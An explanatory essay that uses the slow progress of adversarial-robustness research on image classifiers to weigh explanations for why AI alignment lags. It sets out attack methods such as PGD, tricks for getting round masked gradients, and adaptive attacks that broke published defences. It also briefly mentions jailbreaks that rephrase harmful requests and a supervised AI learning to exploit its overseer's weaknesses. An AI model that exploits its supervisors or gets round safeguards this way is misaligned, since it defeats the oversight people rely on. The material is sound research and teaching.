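# Slow progress in adversarial robustness research and what it says about why AI alignment lags

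## What are adversarial examples, and why do they come up in arguments about alignment?

Researchers in adversarial robustness try to build machine learning models that still give correct answers when someone alters their inputs to cause a mistake. These altered inputs are called adversarial examples, and most of the work concerns models that recognise images. Some alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, see the history of robustness research as a warning about their own field, because many capable people worked for a decade on a problem that looked simple and did not solve it.

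### An image classifier and how to fool it

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label. The program receives the picture as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each colour at each pixel. Google's Inception v3, a neural network, takes pictures of 299 by 299 pixels in three colours, which makes 268,203 numbers, and returns a probability for each of 1,000 labels. Its answer is the label with the highest probability. The rule that leads from the numbers to the label comes from training rather than from a programmer. During training, an algorithm repeatedly runs labelled pictures through the network and adjusts the network's internal settings to reduce its errors.

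An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong but a person would not. *Fooling Neural Networks in the Physical World with 3D Adversarial Objects*, published by the research group labsix in October 2017, shows the best-known one, a photograph of a tabby cat altered so that Inception v3 labels it guacamole, beside the original, which looks the same to a person. Athalye's *A Step-by-Step Guide to Synthesizing Adversarial Examples* explains how to make such a picture. One picks a wrong label (guacamole was an arbitrary choice) and then adjusts the pixels, by much the same method that adjusts the network's weights in training, until the network gives that label a high probability. This took a hundred small steps, and none of the image's 268,203 pixel values changed by more than 2 on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255.

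The simplest form of the trick is fragile. When labsix rotated the doctored cat slightly, the classifier went back to "tabby cat". But an attacker can plan for rotation. Athalye allowed changes of up to 8 on the same scale and searched for one picture that would work across a range of angles. The classifier still labelled the resulting picture "guacamole" when it was rotated. The group also 3D-printed a turtle that the classifier labelled as a rifle from every viewpoint.

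### Threat models, budgets and two kinds of accuracy

Calling a model "robust" means little without saying what it is robust against. Researchers therefore start from a threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows and is allowed to change. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, describes attackers by their goal, knowledge and capability. An attacker may want any wrong answer or a particular one. Some attackers know everything about the model, including its internal settings, while others can only send it inputs and see its outputs. Some can also tamper with the training data, though most research on adversarial examples assumes an attacker who can change only the finished model's inputs.

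The usual threat model for image classifiers is generous about knowledge and strict about change. The attacker knows the whole model and may alter every pixel, but only within a perturbation budget, the largest change allowed to an input. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, give 8/255 as a typical figure: each pixel value may move by at most 8 steps out of 255, or about 3% of the brightness range. In symbols, take a classifier f, an image x with correct label y, and a budget ε. An adversarial example is any image x′ for which

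f(x′) ≠ y, and |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i.

Besides limiting the attacker, a small enough budget keeps the correct answer fixed, so any change of label counts as an error and nobody has to judge the case by eye. Without a budget, an attacker could swap a photograph of a cat for one of a dog, which would change the correct answer along with the model's answer and reveal no error. Real attackers need not stay within the budget, so Rando and colleagues treat robustness within such a budget as necessary but not sufficient for robustness in general.

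Clean accuracy is the percentage of unmodified test inputs that a classifier labels correctly, and robust accuracy is the percentage it still labels correctly under attack within the budget. The two can differ greatly. In a 2024 talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher who has broken many published defences, described a defence that had appeared that year at a leading security conference. It had a clean accuracy of 92% on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten categories. Under Carlini's attack, its accuracy fell to 5%, which is worse than random guessing.

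### From spam filters to deep networks

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) discovered adversarial examples in deep neural networks, the many-layered kind behind modern AI, and coined the name. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, they reported that for every network they studied and every picture they tried, they could find a nearly invisible change that produced an error. This contradicted the assumption, shared by nearly everyone, that a network that recognises objects well would ignore changes too small to see. One of the networks, an image classifier called AlexNet, labelled all the altered photographs they printed for it as "ostrich".

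Two of their comparisons explain why the result disturbed people. In the first, they added so much random noise to images of handwritten digits that a person could hardly read them, and a classifier still got 51% right. Crafted changes less than a tenth as strong reduced accuracy to zero. The errors therefore came from specific changes that chance would almost never produce but a deliberate search finds easily, rather than from a general weakness on poor images. In the second comparison, images crafted to fool one small network also fooled another, with a different number of units, about 20% of the time. Somewhat stronger random noise never fooled the second network, so the transfer could not be explained by a quirk of one training run.

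The problem is older than 2013. Biggio and Roli call the later starting date the main misconception about the field, and trace its first work to 2004, when two groups of researchers studied spam filters. A few well-chosen changes to an email's wording got it past a simple filter and left it readable. By 2013 the methods resembled modern ones. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first appeared in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues attacked detectors of malicious PDF files with the same kind of step-by-step search that later produced the guacamole. They specified what the attacker knew and limited how far the altered file could be from the original, in effect setting a threat model and a perturbation budget. The "ten years" usually quoted for robustness research starts from the deep-learning result, but the problem has been open for more than twenty years, counting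 from the spam-filter work.

### Alignment research and the claim that it lags

Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend, and to show that they do, while capabilities research tries to make them able to do more. The two overlap, because a model that follows instructions better is both better aligned and more useful. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (Griffin, 2026), a note written for colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, acknowledges this overlap and suggests that the useful contrast is between getting what you can measure and getting what you want.

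The alignment lag is the claim that alignment research advances more slowly than capabilities research. People close to the work made this claim repeatedly in 2026. In June, researchers from the AI Security Institute's alignment team and the research group Timaeus founded a nonprofit called Sequent. *Import AI 461* (Clark, 2026) quotes their reason, which is that superintelligent AI may arrive within a few years and it is unclear whether alignment will be ready by then. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer (Mitchell, 2026, *OpenAI scientist urges slowdown on AI race amid safety fears*). Over the same weekend, OpenAI published an account of how AI was speeding up its own research (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

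These are judgements rather than measurements, and there is no common unit for comparing a year of alignment research with a year of capabilities research. Griffin concedes this and proposes a more practical test, which is whether alignment is solved for a given level of capability by the time that level arrives. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, is more optimistic. He argues in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* that models improve in increments and that safeguards can improve along with them.

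### Two explanations

If alignment does lag, the resource explanation is that it has fewer people, less money and less compute. In a March 2023 post, *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, Leopold Aschenbrenner estimated that perhaps 100,000 researchers worked on capabilities and 300 on alignment, though he thought alignment was solvable if people made a serious effort. Olson (2026) makes a similar complaint in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, comparing the leading companies' investment in safety roles to a rounding error beside what they spend on making their systems more powerful. Headcounts also depend on who counts as an alignment researcher. One reply to a June 2026 post, *PSA: Almost nobody is directly working on superintelligent alignment*, estimated that "a few hundred people" work directly on alignment, using a broader definition than the post did.

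The strong form of the resource explanation is that alignment lags only because it is short of people and money, so it would keep pace with capabilities research if it had the same staff and budgets. The weak form is that the shortage contributes to the lag, so more people and money would help but might not close the gap.

According to the verifiability explanation, alignment lags behind capabilities because its results are harder to check. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes the difference. A capabilities team trains a model, scores it on a benchmark, changes the training and repeats, and each round shows whether the last idea worked. An alignment team wants to know whether a model will do something harmful once deployed, but it cannot safely release a dangerous model to find out. It relies instead on indirect tests, such as honesty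 tests, measurements of the model's internal workings or experiments on weaker models, and then has to judge what the results imply about how the model will behave once deployed. Such judgements are hard to supervise, and mistakes in them can go unnoticed.

According to the strong form of the verifiability explanation, alignment lags only because it is hard to check whether the work has succeeded. If alignment researchers had a quick and reliable test of success, they would keep pace even without more staff. In the weak form, this difficulty is one of several causes.

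Few people defend either strong form outright. Aschenbrenner's post comes fairly close to the one about resources. Bowkis and colleagues mainly discuss what would go wrong if AI agents took over alignment research, and do not say that hard checking explains the whole lag. But the strong forms are the ones that a historical record can contradict, and they point to different remedies. Funders should hire if the lag comes from a lack of resources, but if it comes from the difficulty of checking, hiring would mostly produce more work that nobody can evaluate.

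### Carlini's talk in Vienna

Alignment researchers encountered the comparison with robustness research mainly through Carlini's talk. He spoke on 21 July 2024 at the Vienna Alignment Workshop, a one-day meeting with 129 participants, according to the organisers' account, *Vienna Alignment Workshop 2024*. Carlini introduced himself as a computer security person who probably knew less about alignment than almost anyone in the room, and presented his field as a cautionary tale.

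Carlini's parallel was about worst cases. A language model refuses when asked how to kill everyone, but answers when the request is rephrased using one of many known jailbreaks. The model looks aligned on ordinary inputs, just as a classifier looks accurate on ordinary pictures, and both fail when someone searches for inputs that break them. Carlini argued that attacks matter even apart from the threat of malicious users. If a determined attacker cannot produce a failure, chance will not produce it either, so attacks are a good way to estimate the worst a system can do.

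Researchers had written over 9,000 papers on adversarial examples in ten years, but Carlini said they had made "very limited progress on this one small problem". This was despite the fact that it was easy, in principle, to tell whether a defence worked. Carlini said he could do so within two days for a new image classifier defence. Alignment had neither a formal statement of its goal nor a comparable test, and he told the audience that they had "a harder problem, and maybe less time". He advised them to choose problems that do not require solving adversarial examples.

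Others had already connected adversarial robustness to alignment. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR AI, pointed out that many alignment proposals use one AI system to help train or check another, and that the supervised system might learn to exploit its supervisor's weaknesses. The link there is technical, because those proposals may fail if robustness stays unsolved. Stanislav Fort's post *Solving adversarial attacks in computer vision* instead treats the vision problem as analogous to alignment as a whole. Carlini drew attention to the field's track record, and by September 2024 Willison (2024) was quoting his line about 9,000 papers to a general software audience. In 2026, Rando and colleagues, including Carlini, still described robustness to small perturbations as a largely unsolved "toy" problem.

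### What a funded and checkable field can show

Alignment and capabilities research differ in both their resources and how easily their results can be checked, so comparing them cannot show which difference explains why alignment lags. Robustness research has both advantages that alignment is supposed to lack, ample resources and results that are easy to check.

| Field | Resources | Checking results | Strong resource explanation predicts | Strong verifiability explanation predicts | Reported pace |
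|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | Ample | Easy | Fast | Fast | Fast |
| Alignment research | Scarce | Hard | Slow | Slow | Slow |
| Robustness of image classifiers | Ample | Easy | Fast | Fast | Slow |

If alignment is held back only by a shortage of people and money, a similar field with enough of both should move quickly. The same should be true of a similar field with easy checking if the only obstacle is that alignment results are hard to check. Robustness research had thousands of papers and a two-day test but still moved slowly, which is evidence against both single-cause explanations.

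The record of robustness research does not favour either explanation over the other. Its 9,000 papers did not solve the problem, even though results were easy to check. Inferring from the number of papers that the bottleneck must be verification rather than resources is therefore no better than inferring the opposite from the easy checking. To separate the explanations, we would need a field with only one of these advantages, such as a well-funded field whose results nobody can check. The weaker claims, that resources and verification each help, could still be true, since robustness research might have gone slower still with less money or poorer tests.

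A defender of either strong form can still dispute the table's third row, arguing that the field had less money than the paper count suggests, or that its checks were less dependable in practice than in principle. They can also accept the row but argue that robustness is a harder problem than alignment, so slow progress on robustness is no guide to progress on alignment. That second argument contradicts Carlini, who thought alignment was harder.

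## How much money, labour and attention did robustness research receive?

Robustness research is a test of the resource explanation only if the field was well resourced, and so far the evidence for that is Carlini's figure of 9,000 papers. But a paper count measures output, and researchers can write many papers with little money, small computers and no customers. Nobody appears to have added up what governments, universities and companies spent on robustness research. The available evidence is two long lists of papers, part of the budget of one US military programme, and some surveys of whether companies cared about the problem.

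### Thousands of papers, loosely counted

Carlini kept a public list of papers on adversarial examples and described it as unfiltered (Carlini 2018). The list had just over 1,000 entries in November 2019 and 13,697 when it stopped in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*, so roughly nine-tenths of the entries were added in its last six years.

A research group at Waseda University in Tokyo has continued the list, adding 2,806 papers by 1 September 2026, including 226 from August. The two lists together contain 16,503 papers, and the recent pace is about 240 a month.

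A simple program chooses the papers on the Waseda list. It gives each new paper on arXiv, the website where most machine learning researchers post their work, a score from 0 to 100% by comparing the words that are common in that paper but rare elsewhere with the words in Carlini's 13,697 entries. Papers that score at least 40% go on the list. In a test that paired papers from Carlini's list with other papers, the program gave the paper from Carlini's list the higher score 99.8% of the time. The program therefore imitates Carlini's list well, but this makes the Waseda list broad too, and the low cut-off adds papers that, going by their scores, probably do not belong.

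The count covers a broad range of topics. The August 2026 entries include papers on jailbreaks, planting false documents for a language model to retrieve, hidden triggers in speech software, and web firewalls. Even the entries that scored 99% include papers on malware detectors and computer network intrusion. All of these papers concern the security of machine learning, but solving every problem they address would not produce a robust image classifier. The steady flow of papers therefore does not show that as many people as before are working on the original problem.

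Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues read all 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning that appeared at the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, and reported in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022) that 63% focused on computer vision. If the same share held for Carlini's list, about 8,600 of its papers would be about vision. This is a rough estimate because security conferences may not be typical. Many vision papers also concern tasks other than labelling pictures.

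### The GARD programme

The best-documented public money came from DARPA, the agency that funds speculative research for the US military. In February 2019 it announced the Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) programme. DARPA (2019) gave the example of an altered stop sign that a self-driving car's software read as a 45 mph speed limit. In its call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), DARPA described researchers as "increasingly pessimistic" about whether defences could keep up with attacks.

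GARD had three aims: a theory of why models are vulnerable, defences that work against broad classes of attack, and a realistic way of testing them. DARPA planned for 48 months of work from December 2019, in phases of 12, 18 and 18 months. It also set numerical targets, based on how much of the accuracy lost to an attack a defence wins back:

recovered share = (M − P) / (N − P)

Here N is the model's accuracy when nobody attacks it, P is its accuracy under attack without a defence, and M is its accuracy under attack with the new defence. A perfect defence scores 1. For images, DARPA wanted more than 0.3 in the first phase, 0.7 in the second and 0.95 in the third, which meant getting close to a solution within four years. If a classifier gets 90% right normally and 10% under attack, the three targets would require it to get more than 34%, 66% and 86% right under attack with the new defence.

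The work went to both companies and universities. DARPA's *GARD* page credits Two Six Technologies, IBM, MITRE, the University of Chicago and Google Research with the programme's public tools. In April 2020, Intel announced that it would lead another team with Georgia Tech, describing the four-year effort only as "multimillion-dollar" (Intel, 2020).

The University of Maryland reported that its DARPA award was $3.1 million over four years. *DARPA Awards $3.1M for ML Researchers to Counter Rising Threat of Attacks*, from the university's computing institute (UMIACS), names six professors on the project. Divided equally, the grant comes to about $130,000 per professor per year, which might pay for one or two doctoral students each. That is a good academic grant, but it would not pay for a large engineering team.

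The programme as a whole was larger, though its full cost is unclear. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) shows $6.1 million for fiscal year 2019 and a request for $17.2 million for 2020. The Pentagon requested $10 million for 2024 and nothing for 2025, when the programme was ending, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery*. Those amounts total about $33 million, excluding 2021 to 2023. If each of those three years cost between $10 million and $17 million, the total would be roughly $63 million to $85 million. This is only an extrapolation from budget requests, and the peak years may have cost more.

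GARD was not unusually large for DARPA. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2* for applied research (2019) requested more for each of two related programmes in 2020 than for GARD: $26.1 million for making AI systems explain their conclusions, and $25.6 million for assuring the safety of autonomous systems that learn. DefenseScoop reported that DARPA had put more than $2 billion into its wider AI campaign between 2018 and early 2024. Only part of GARD's money went to the problem of small changes to pictures, because the programme also covered sound, video, physical objects such as stickers on signs, and attackers who tamper with training data.

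In December 2021 DARPA (2021) released GARD's testbed, datasets and tools to the public. The DARPA programme page lists four products:

- Armory, a platform for running repeatable tests of defences;
- the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a collection of software for attacking and defending models;
- APRICOT, a dataset for studying printed patches that fool object detectors;
- a self-study collection from Google Research, with "test dummies" that represent common ideas for defences.

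Most of this helps people test defences or learn how to test them. Matt Turek, a deputy office director at DARPA, also told an audience that the programme had built "state-of-the-art defenses" and that the Pentagon's AI office had received some of the programme's tools. Neither Turek's account nor the programme page includes a score against the 0.95 target.

DARPA then turned to assessing how vulnerable military AI systems already in use are to attack (Military & Aerospace Electronics, *How vulnerable is battlefield artificial intelligence (AI) to cyber and electronic warfare*, 2025). In March 2025 it sought proposals for SABER, a programme on ways of doing this (DARPA, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, 2025).

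### Researcher time and computing power

Google, IBM and Intel all had researchers on GARD, but there is no public figure for what these companies themselves spent on robustness, and no headcount for the field. The number of papers allows a rough estimate of the labour. If an average paper took between three months and a year of one person's full-time work, the 13,697 papers on Carlini's list took between about 3,400 and 13,700 person-years. That is equivalent to between 285 and 1,140 people working full time over the twelve years from 2013 to 2025. The number was lower than this average in the early years, when there were few papers, and higher later. Excluding the papers on neighbouring topics would reduce the estimate for the whole period.

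The field's total computing power is also unknown, but the signs are that most projects used little. Apruzzese and colleagues found that 80% of the papers they read ran their experiments on standard benchmarks. DARPA complained in 2019 that much of the work on images used datasets too simple to test large-scale defences properly. It also noted that adversarial training, which means training a model on attacked inputs generated along the way, was slow. Each training step includes a search for inputs that fool the model, so the method costs several times as much as ordinary training. A university group can afford that on small pictures much more easily than on large ones. (The computing power behind the best robust models comes up later, with their results.)

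Robustness research had plenty of people by academic standards, but not all of them could necessarily run large experiments. This matters when comparing the field with capabilities research, where much of the progress has come from training larger models on more data.

### Attacks, defences and repeated work

The paper lists do not separate attacks from defences. Judging only by their titles, eight of the first twenty papers on the Waseda list for August 2026 present defences, six present attacks, and six do both or something else, such as building a benchmark. This is a small sample, but it suggests that researchers did not simply neglect defence. GARD deliberately favoured defence. Its contractors had to work with published attacks, and inventing new ones was outside the programme's scope.

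Much of the defensive work nevertheless produced defences that were later broken. In *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, Carlini (2020) described spending two months with three colleagues breaking thirteen published defences. About two years earlier, Carlini had done a similar exercise with Anish Athalye and David Wagner on defences from a single 2018 conference. Even if all four researchers worked on nothing else, breaking the thirteen defences took eight person-months, or less than three weeks of one person's time per defence. The thirteen teams that designed, tested and wrote up those defences had put in more work than that.

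Nobody has measured what share of the field's labour went into repeating mistakes in this way, but the problem was large enough for DARPA to build a programme around it. In its call for proposals, DARPA described existing defences as reactive and specific to particular attacks, and it excluded research aimed only at defending against a specific attack. This matters for the resource explanation because the number of papers overstates how much effort went into new approaches.

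### Little demand from industry

Companies were much less interested in the problem than academics were. Apruzzese and colleagues, some of whom worked at Meta and the security company Norton, argued that real attackers rarely use the methods in research papers because simpler tricks work. In one case study, they examined web pages that had confused a commercial phishing detector and found no evidence that anyone had used adversarial examples against it.

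They also gathered five studies of practitioners. In 2020, Kumar and colleagues surveyed 28 companies and found that most did not know how to respond to attacks on machine learning. The companies worried mainly about tampering with training data. In 2021, Sun and colleagues found that 41% of the machine-learning mobile apps they studied did nothing to protect their models. When Grosse and colleagues asked practitioners in 2022 about defending against attacks on machine learning, the general reaction was "Why do so?"

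Demand was low partly because some developers had considered the threat and decided it was minor, and partly because others knew too little about it. Boenisch and colleagues reported in 2021 that many developers had never thought about it. A year later, Bieringer and colleagues found that a third of the developers they interviewed felt insecure about such attacks, but most did not know enough to prevent them.

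The clearest case of a considered judgement came from Sophos, a security software company. Its head of AI, Konstantin Berlin, said in 2022 that the expensive part of an attack is building a tool that produces many different attacks without leaving a recognisable mark, not computing an adversarial example. He also asked why a company should prioritise this threat when more common attacks were already getting past its detectors.

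Even Intel, which took DARPA's money, agreed that the threat was mostly in the future, calling adversarial attacks "rare" when it announced its GARD contract. The research is still worthwhile because attackers may turn to adversarial examples once easier methods stop working, and Apruzzese and colleagues accept that nobody can rule out more capable attackers. The evidence also ends in 2022, before chatbots came into wide use and gave companies a more immediate reason to worry about hostile inputs.

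Weak demand still affects what we can learn from the field about resources. A company that sells a more capable model can spend the revenue on the next one. For most of this period, a more robust image classifier had few buyers, particularly if it was slower to train or less accurate on ordinary pictures. Researchers could get a publication or a grant for a new defence, but few had a customer who would notice if it failed.

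### How far "well resourced" applies

Robustness research was well resourced for an academic subfield. It produced thousands of papers, had at least one government programme that probably cost tens of millions of dollars, and employed researchers at several of the largest technology companies. It had an estimated 285 to 1,140 full-time researchers, and the low end of that range is about the same as the 300 people Aschenbrenner counted in alignment in 2023. This is evidence against the version of the resource explanation in which a few hundred more researchers would be enough.

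Robustness research was a small field compared with the development of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Leading developers each spend billions of dollars a year, while GARD probably cost less than $100 million in total. Robustness research had ample resources by academic standards, but it never had the budgets, computing power or paying customers of capabilities research. We therefore can't tell from its slow progress what would have happened with those resources.

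## How is a robustness claim checked, and how reliable is the check?

Robustness research's second supposed advantage over alignment is that its results are easy to check. A typical claim is a number, for example that a classifier keeps 55% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 when an attacker may change each pixel value by up to 8/255. Anyone with a copy of the classifier can attack the test pictures and count how many it still gets right. But the count overstates robustness if the attack is weak, and researchers tested many published defences with attacks that were much too weak.

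### The objective and the standard attack

Training works by reducing a quantity called the loss. The loss L(θ, x, y) measures how badly a network with internal settings θ does on a picture x with correct label y. The usual choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label, so a probability of 90% costs about 0.1 and a probability of 1% costs about 4.6. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used the loss to state the goal of robustness as a single formula:

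min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], where |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i.

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the change δ, within the budget ε, that raises the loss most. E averages this worst-case loss over pictures, and the outer minimum is the defender's problem of choosing the settings θ that keep the average low. Training a robust network means solving both problems together. Checking a finished network is simpler because θ is fixed and only the attacker's problem remains.

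The standard way to attack it is projected gradient descent (PGD). The gradient is a list with one entry per pixel value. Each entry gives the direction in which that value should move to raise the loss, and how steeply the loss would rise. The attack has five steps:

1. Start from the original picture, or from a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture.
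3. Move every pixel value by a small fixed step α, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative.
4. Pull any value that has gone past the budget back to the limit.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, often a hundred times or more, and see whether the label has changed.

One round in symbols, with Π for the pulling back, is

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) ).

Suppose a pixel value starts at 100 on a scale of 0 to 255, the budget is 8 and the step is 2. If its gradient entry is positive in every round, the value rises to 102, 104, 106 and 108, then stays at 108. If the entry turns negative, the value comes back down.

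An older attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes one step of the full size ε. Many small steps usually work better because a deep network's response is curved, so the gradient at the original picture poorly predicts the response further away. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual pictures. The runs ended at different points but with very similar losses, so the researchers conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. They accepted that a few isolated points with a much higher loss might still exist.

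In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini pointed out that being able to find errors by following a gradient is unusual in computer security. An ordinary compiled program has no gradient that leads to its bugs, so people have to look for them one by one. But if developers can train a network by gradient descent, an attacker can use the same procedure to search for its errors. This is the basis for the claim that an expert can check a new image defence in two days.

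### A worked example

A linear classifier shows why the search is so effective. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 values. Suppose the classifier multiplies each value by a weight of +0.01 or −0.01, adds the results into a score, and answers "cat" if the score is positive and "dog" if it is negative. Brightness runs from 0 to 1, and a budget of 8/255 is about 0.031 on that scale.

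The gradient of the score with respect to each pixel value is just that value's weight. To turn a cat into a dog, the attacker lowers every value that has a positive weight and raises every value that has a negative one, each by the full budget. All 3,072 changes push the score the same way, so the total shift is

3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96.

Now suppose that a coin flip decides whether each value goes up or down by the same amount. Most of the changes cancel out, and the typical shift (the standard deviation) is

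√3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.017.

The attack is about 55 times as strong as noise of the same size. A cat picture with a score of 0.5 would almost always keep its label under the noise, since changing the label would take a shift 29 times the typical one, but the attack lowers the score to −0.46. The attack's advantage grows with the square root of the number of pixel values, so it would be about 518 times as strong as noise for a picture with the 268,203 values that Inception v3 takes. This explains why Szegedy and colleagues could fool networks with faint crafted changes when much stronger noise did little. Testing a defence with random noise is therefore almost useless.

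For a linear classifier, the same sum can also prove that a picture is safe. No change within the budget can shift the score by more than 0.96, so a picture with a score of 1.2 is safe from every attack within that budget, including those nobody has invented yet. Deep networks have no such simple formula for the worst case.

### What a failed attack means

A successful attack proves that a deep network is not robust on that picture. A sceptic can verify this in seconds, without trusting the attacker, by running the altered picture through the network, checking the label and confirming that no pixel value moved by more than the budget. A failed attack is ambiguous, because either no adversarial example exists within the budget or the search missed one.

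Attacks are therefore a one-sided check, since they can show that a robustness claim is false but not that it is true. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes the same asymmetry, in which an attacker needs only one way past a defence but the defender has to show that there is none.

Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy. If an attack leaves 550 of 1,000 pictures correctly labelled, the true figure is at most 55% and could be zero, because a better attack might make the model mislabel the rest. Tuning an attack badly improves the defence's score, whereas tuning a model badly lowers its score on an ordinary benchmark.

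### Certified robustness

A lower bound on robust accuracy requires a mathematical argument. Certified robustness is a guarantee from such an argument that no change within the budget alters the model's answer on a given input. A classifier's certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that it labels correctly with this guarantee, and its true robust accuracy is at least that high.

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) distinguishes exact methods from conservative ones. An exact method determines whether a picture has an adversarial example within the budget. As of 2019, no exact method had worked on networks with more than about 100,000 activations (the intermediate numbers a network computes), a moderate size for an image classifier. A conservative method either guarantees that a picture is safe or gives no guarantee, and it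 sometimes gives none for a picture that is safe.

Randomised smoothing is a conservative method that works with a network of any size. One takes an ordinary classifier, adds random noise of strength σ to the picture many times, and records the label each time. The "smoothed" classifier's answer is the most common label. Let pA be the probability of that label under noise and pB the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that the smoothed answer stays the same for every change to the picture with a length below

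R = (σ/2) × ( Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB) ).

Here Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.977) is about 2 and Φ⁻¹(0.023) is about −2. If the noise strength is 0.25 and the classifier answers "cat" on 97.7% of noisy copies and "dog" on the rest, the guaranteed radius is 0.125 × 4 = 0.5.

The proof works because the noisy copies of a picture and the noisy copies of a slightly altered version overlap heavily. If the ordinary classifier labels nearly all copies of the original "cat", it must also label many copies of the altered picture "cat". Cohen and colleagues worked out which classifier would do worst on the altered picture while still matching the probabilities observed on the original. They then calculated the radius, which is the size of alteration needed to change even that classifier's majority answer. The proof holds however the network works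 inside. They also proved that nobody can guarantee a larger radius from these probabilities alone.

The guarantee comes at a cost in accuracy. Cohen and colleagues reported these results on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories:

| Guaranteed radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy on unmodified pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
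| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

For comparison, Inception v3 without any defence gets 78% of unmodified ImageNet pictures right.

The radii are also small. They measure the length of a change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values, rather than the largest change to any one value. An attacker who changes all 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour picture by 8/255 makes a change of length 12.2, about four times the largest radius in the table. Nobody can calculate pA exactly for a neural network, so each prediction takes extra computing time to run the network on many noisy copies, and there is still a small chance that the guarantee is wrong.

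A year later, Croce and Hein judged in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020) that certified methods could not yet compete with adversarial training on data like CIFAR-10 when the allowed perturbations were large. Researchers could prove modest robustness claims, but most papers' claims still depended on testing with attacks.

When a certificate and an attack both work on the same model, they can narrow its robust accuracy to a small range. Croce and Hein attacked a classifier of handwritten digits that other researchers had trained to be easy to certify. The certificate guaranteed a robust accuracy of at least 93.32%, and the attack showed it was at most 93.96%, so only 64 of the 10,000 test digits remained undecided. The model's designers had measured 96.38% with their own attack, which was too high by at least 2.4 percentage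 points.

### Gradient masking

A defence can make the gradient useless without removing the adversarial examples. This is called gradient masking, and it has misled more defence researchers than any other problem. For example, a defence might round every pixel value to one of a few brightness levels before the network receives the picture. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and PGD never moves from its starting point. A slightly larger change might still fool the network.

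Masking can also happen by accident. A classifier computes a score for each label and converts the scores into probabilities. If a designer multiplies all the scores by a large constant, the classifier's answers don't change, but the probability of the top label becomes so close to 100% that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. Croce and Hein examined a CIFAR-10 model with this problem. Its accuracy was 80% under an attack that used the standard loss, but 40% under a set of attacks that included some unaffected by the scaling.

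Athalye and colleagues found three causes of masking in published defences, and a way round each:

| Cause | Why PGD fails | How the attacker gets round it |
|---|---|---|
| A step such as rounding has no useful slope | The gradient is missing or wrong | Run the step as normal, but use the slope of a smooth substitute when computing the gradient |
| The defence changes the picture or the network at random | One gradient reflects only one random draw | Average the gradient over many draws |
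| The defence passes the picture through a network many times | The gradient becomes uselessly large or small | Restate the problem in different variables so that the repeated passes drop out |

They called the smooth-substitute method Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, or BPDA.

Readers can often spot masking from a paper's own results. Athalye and colleagues list several results that should not occur when an attack works properly. For example, a one-step attack should not beat a many-step attack, and an attacker who can only send inputs should not beat one who knows the whole model. Accuracy should fall as the attack budget grows and reach zero when the budget is unlimited.

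Arithmetic alone is enough to refute some robustness claims. In a 2024 post, *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, Carlini considers an attacker who may change each pixel value by up to half the brightness range, which is enough to turn every picture into the same plain grey square. With ten equally common categories, no classifier can get more than 10% right under this attack, so any higher figure must come from a mistake in the test.

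### Adaptive attacks on published defences

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the specific defence it targets. Between 2017 and 2020, three teams used adaptive attacks to re-examine other researchers' published defences.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested the ten detectors proposed in the first seven papers on detecting adversarial examples. A detector only has to notice that someone has altered a picture, not label the picture correctly. Carlini and Wagner tested each detector against up to three kinds of attacker, who either didn't know the detector existed, knew its design but not its trained settings, or knew everything about it. Six of the ten did significantly worse than their designers believed, even when the attacker didn't know they existed.

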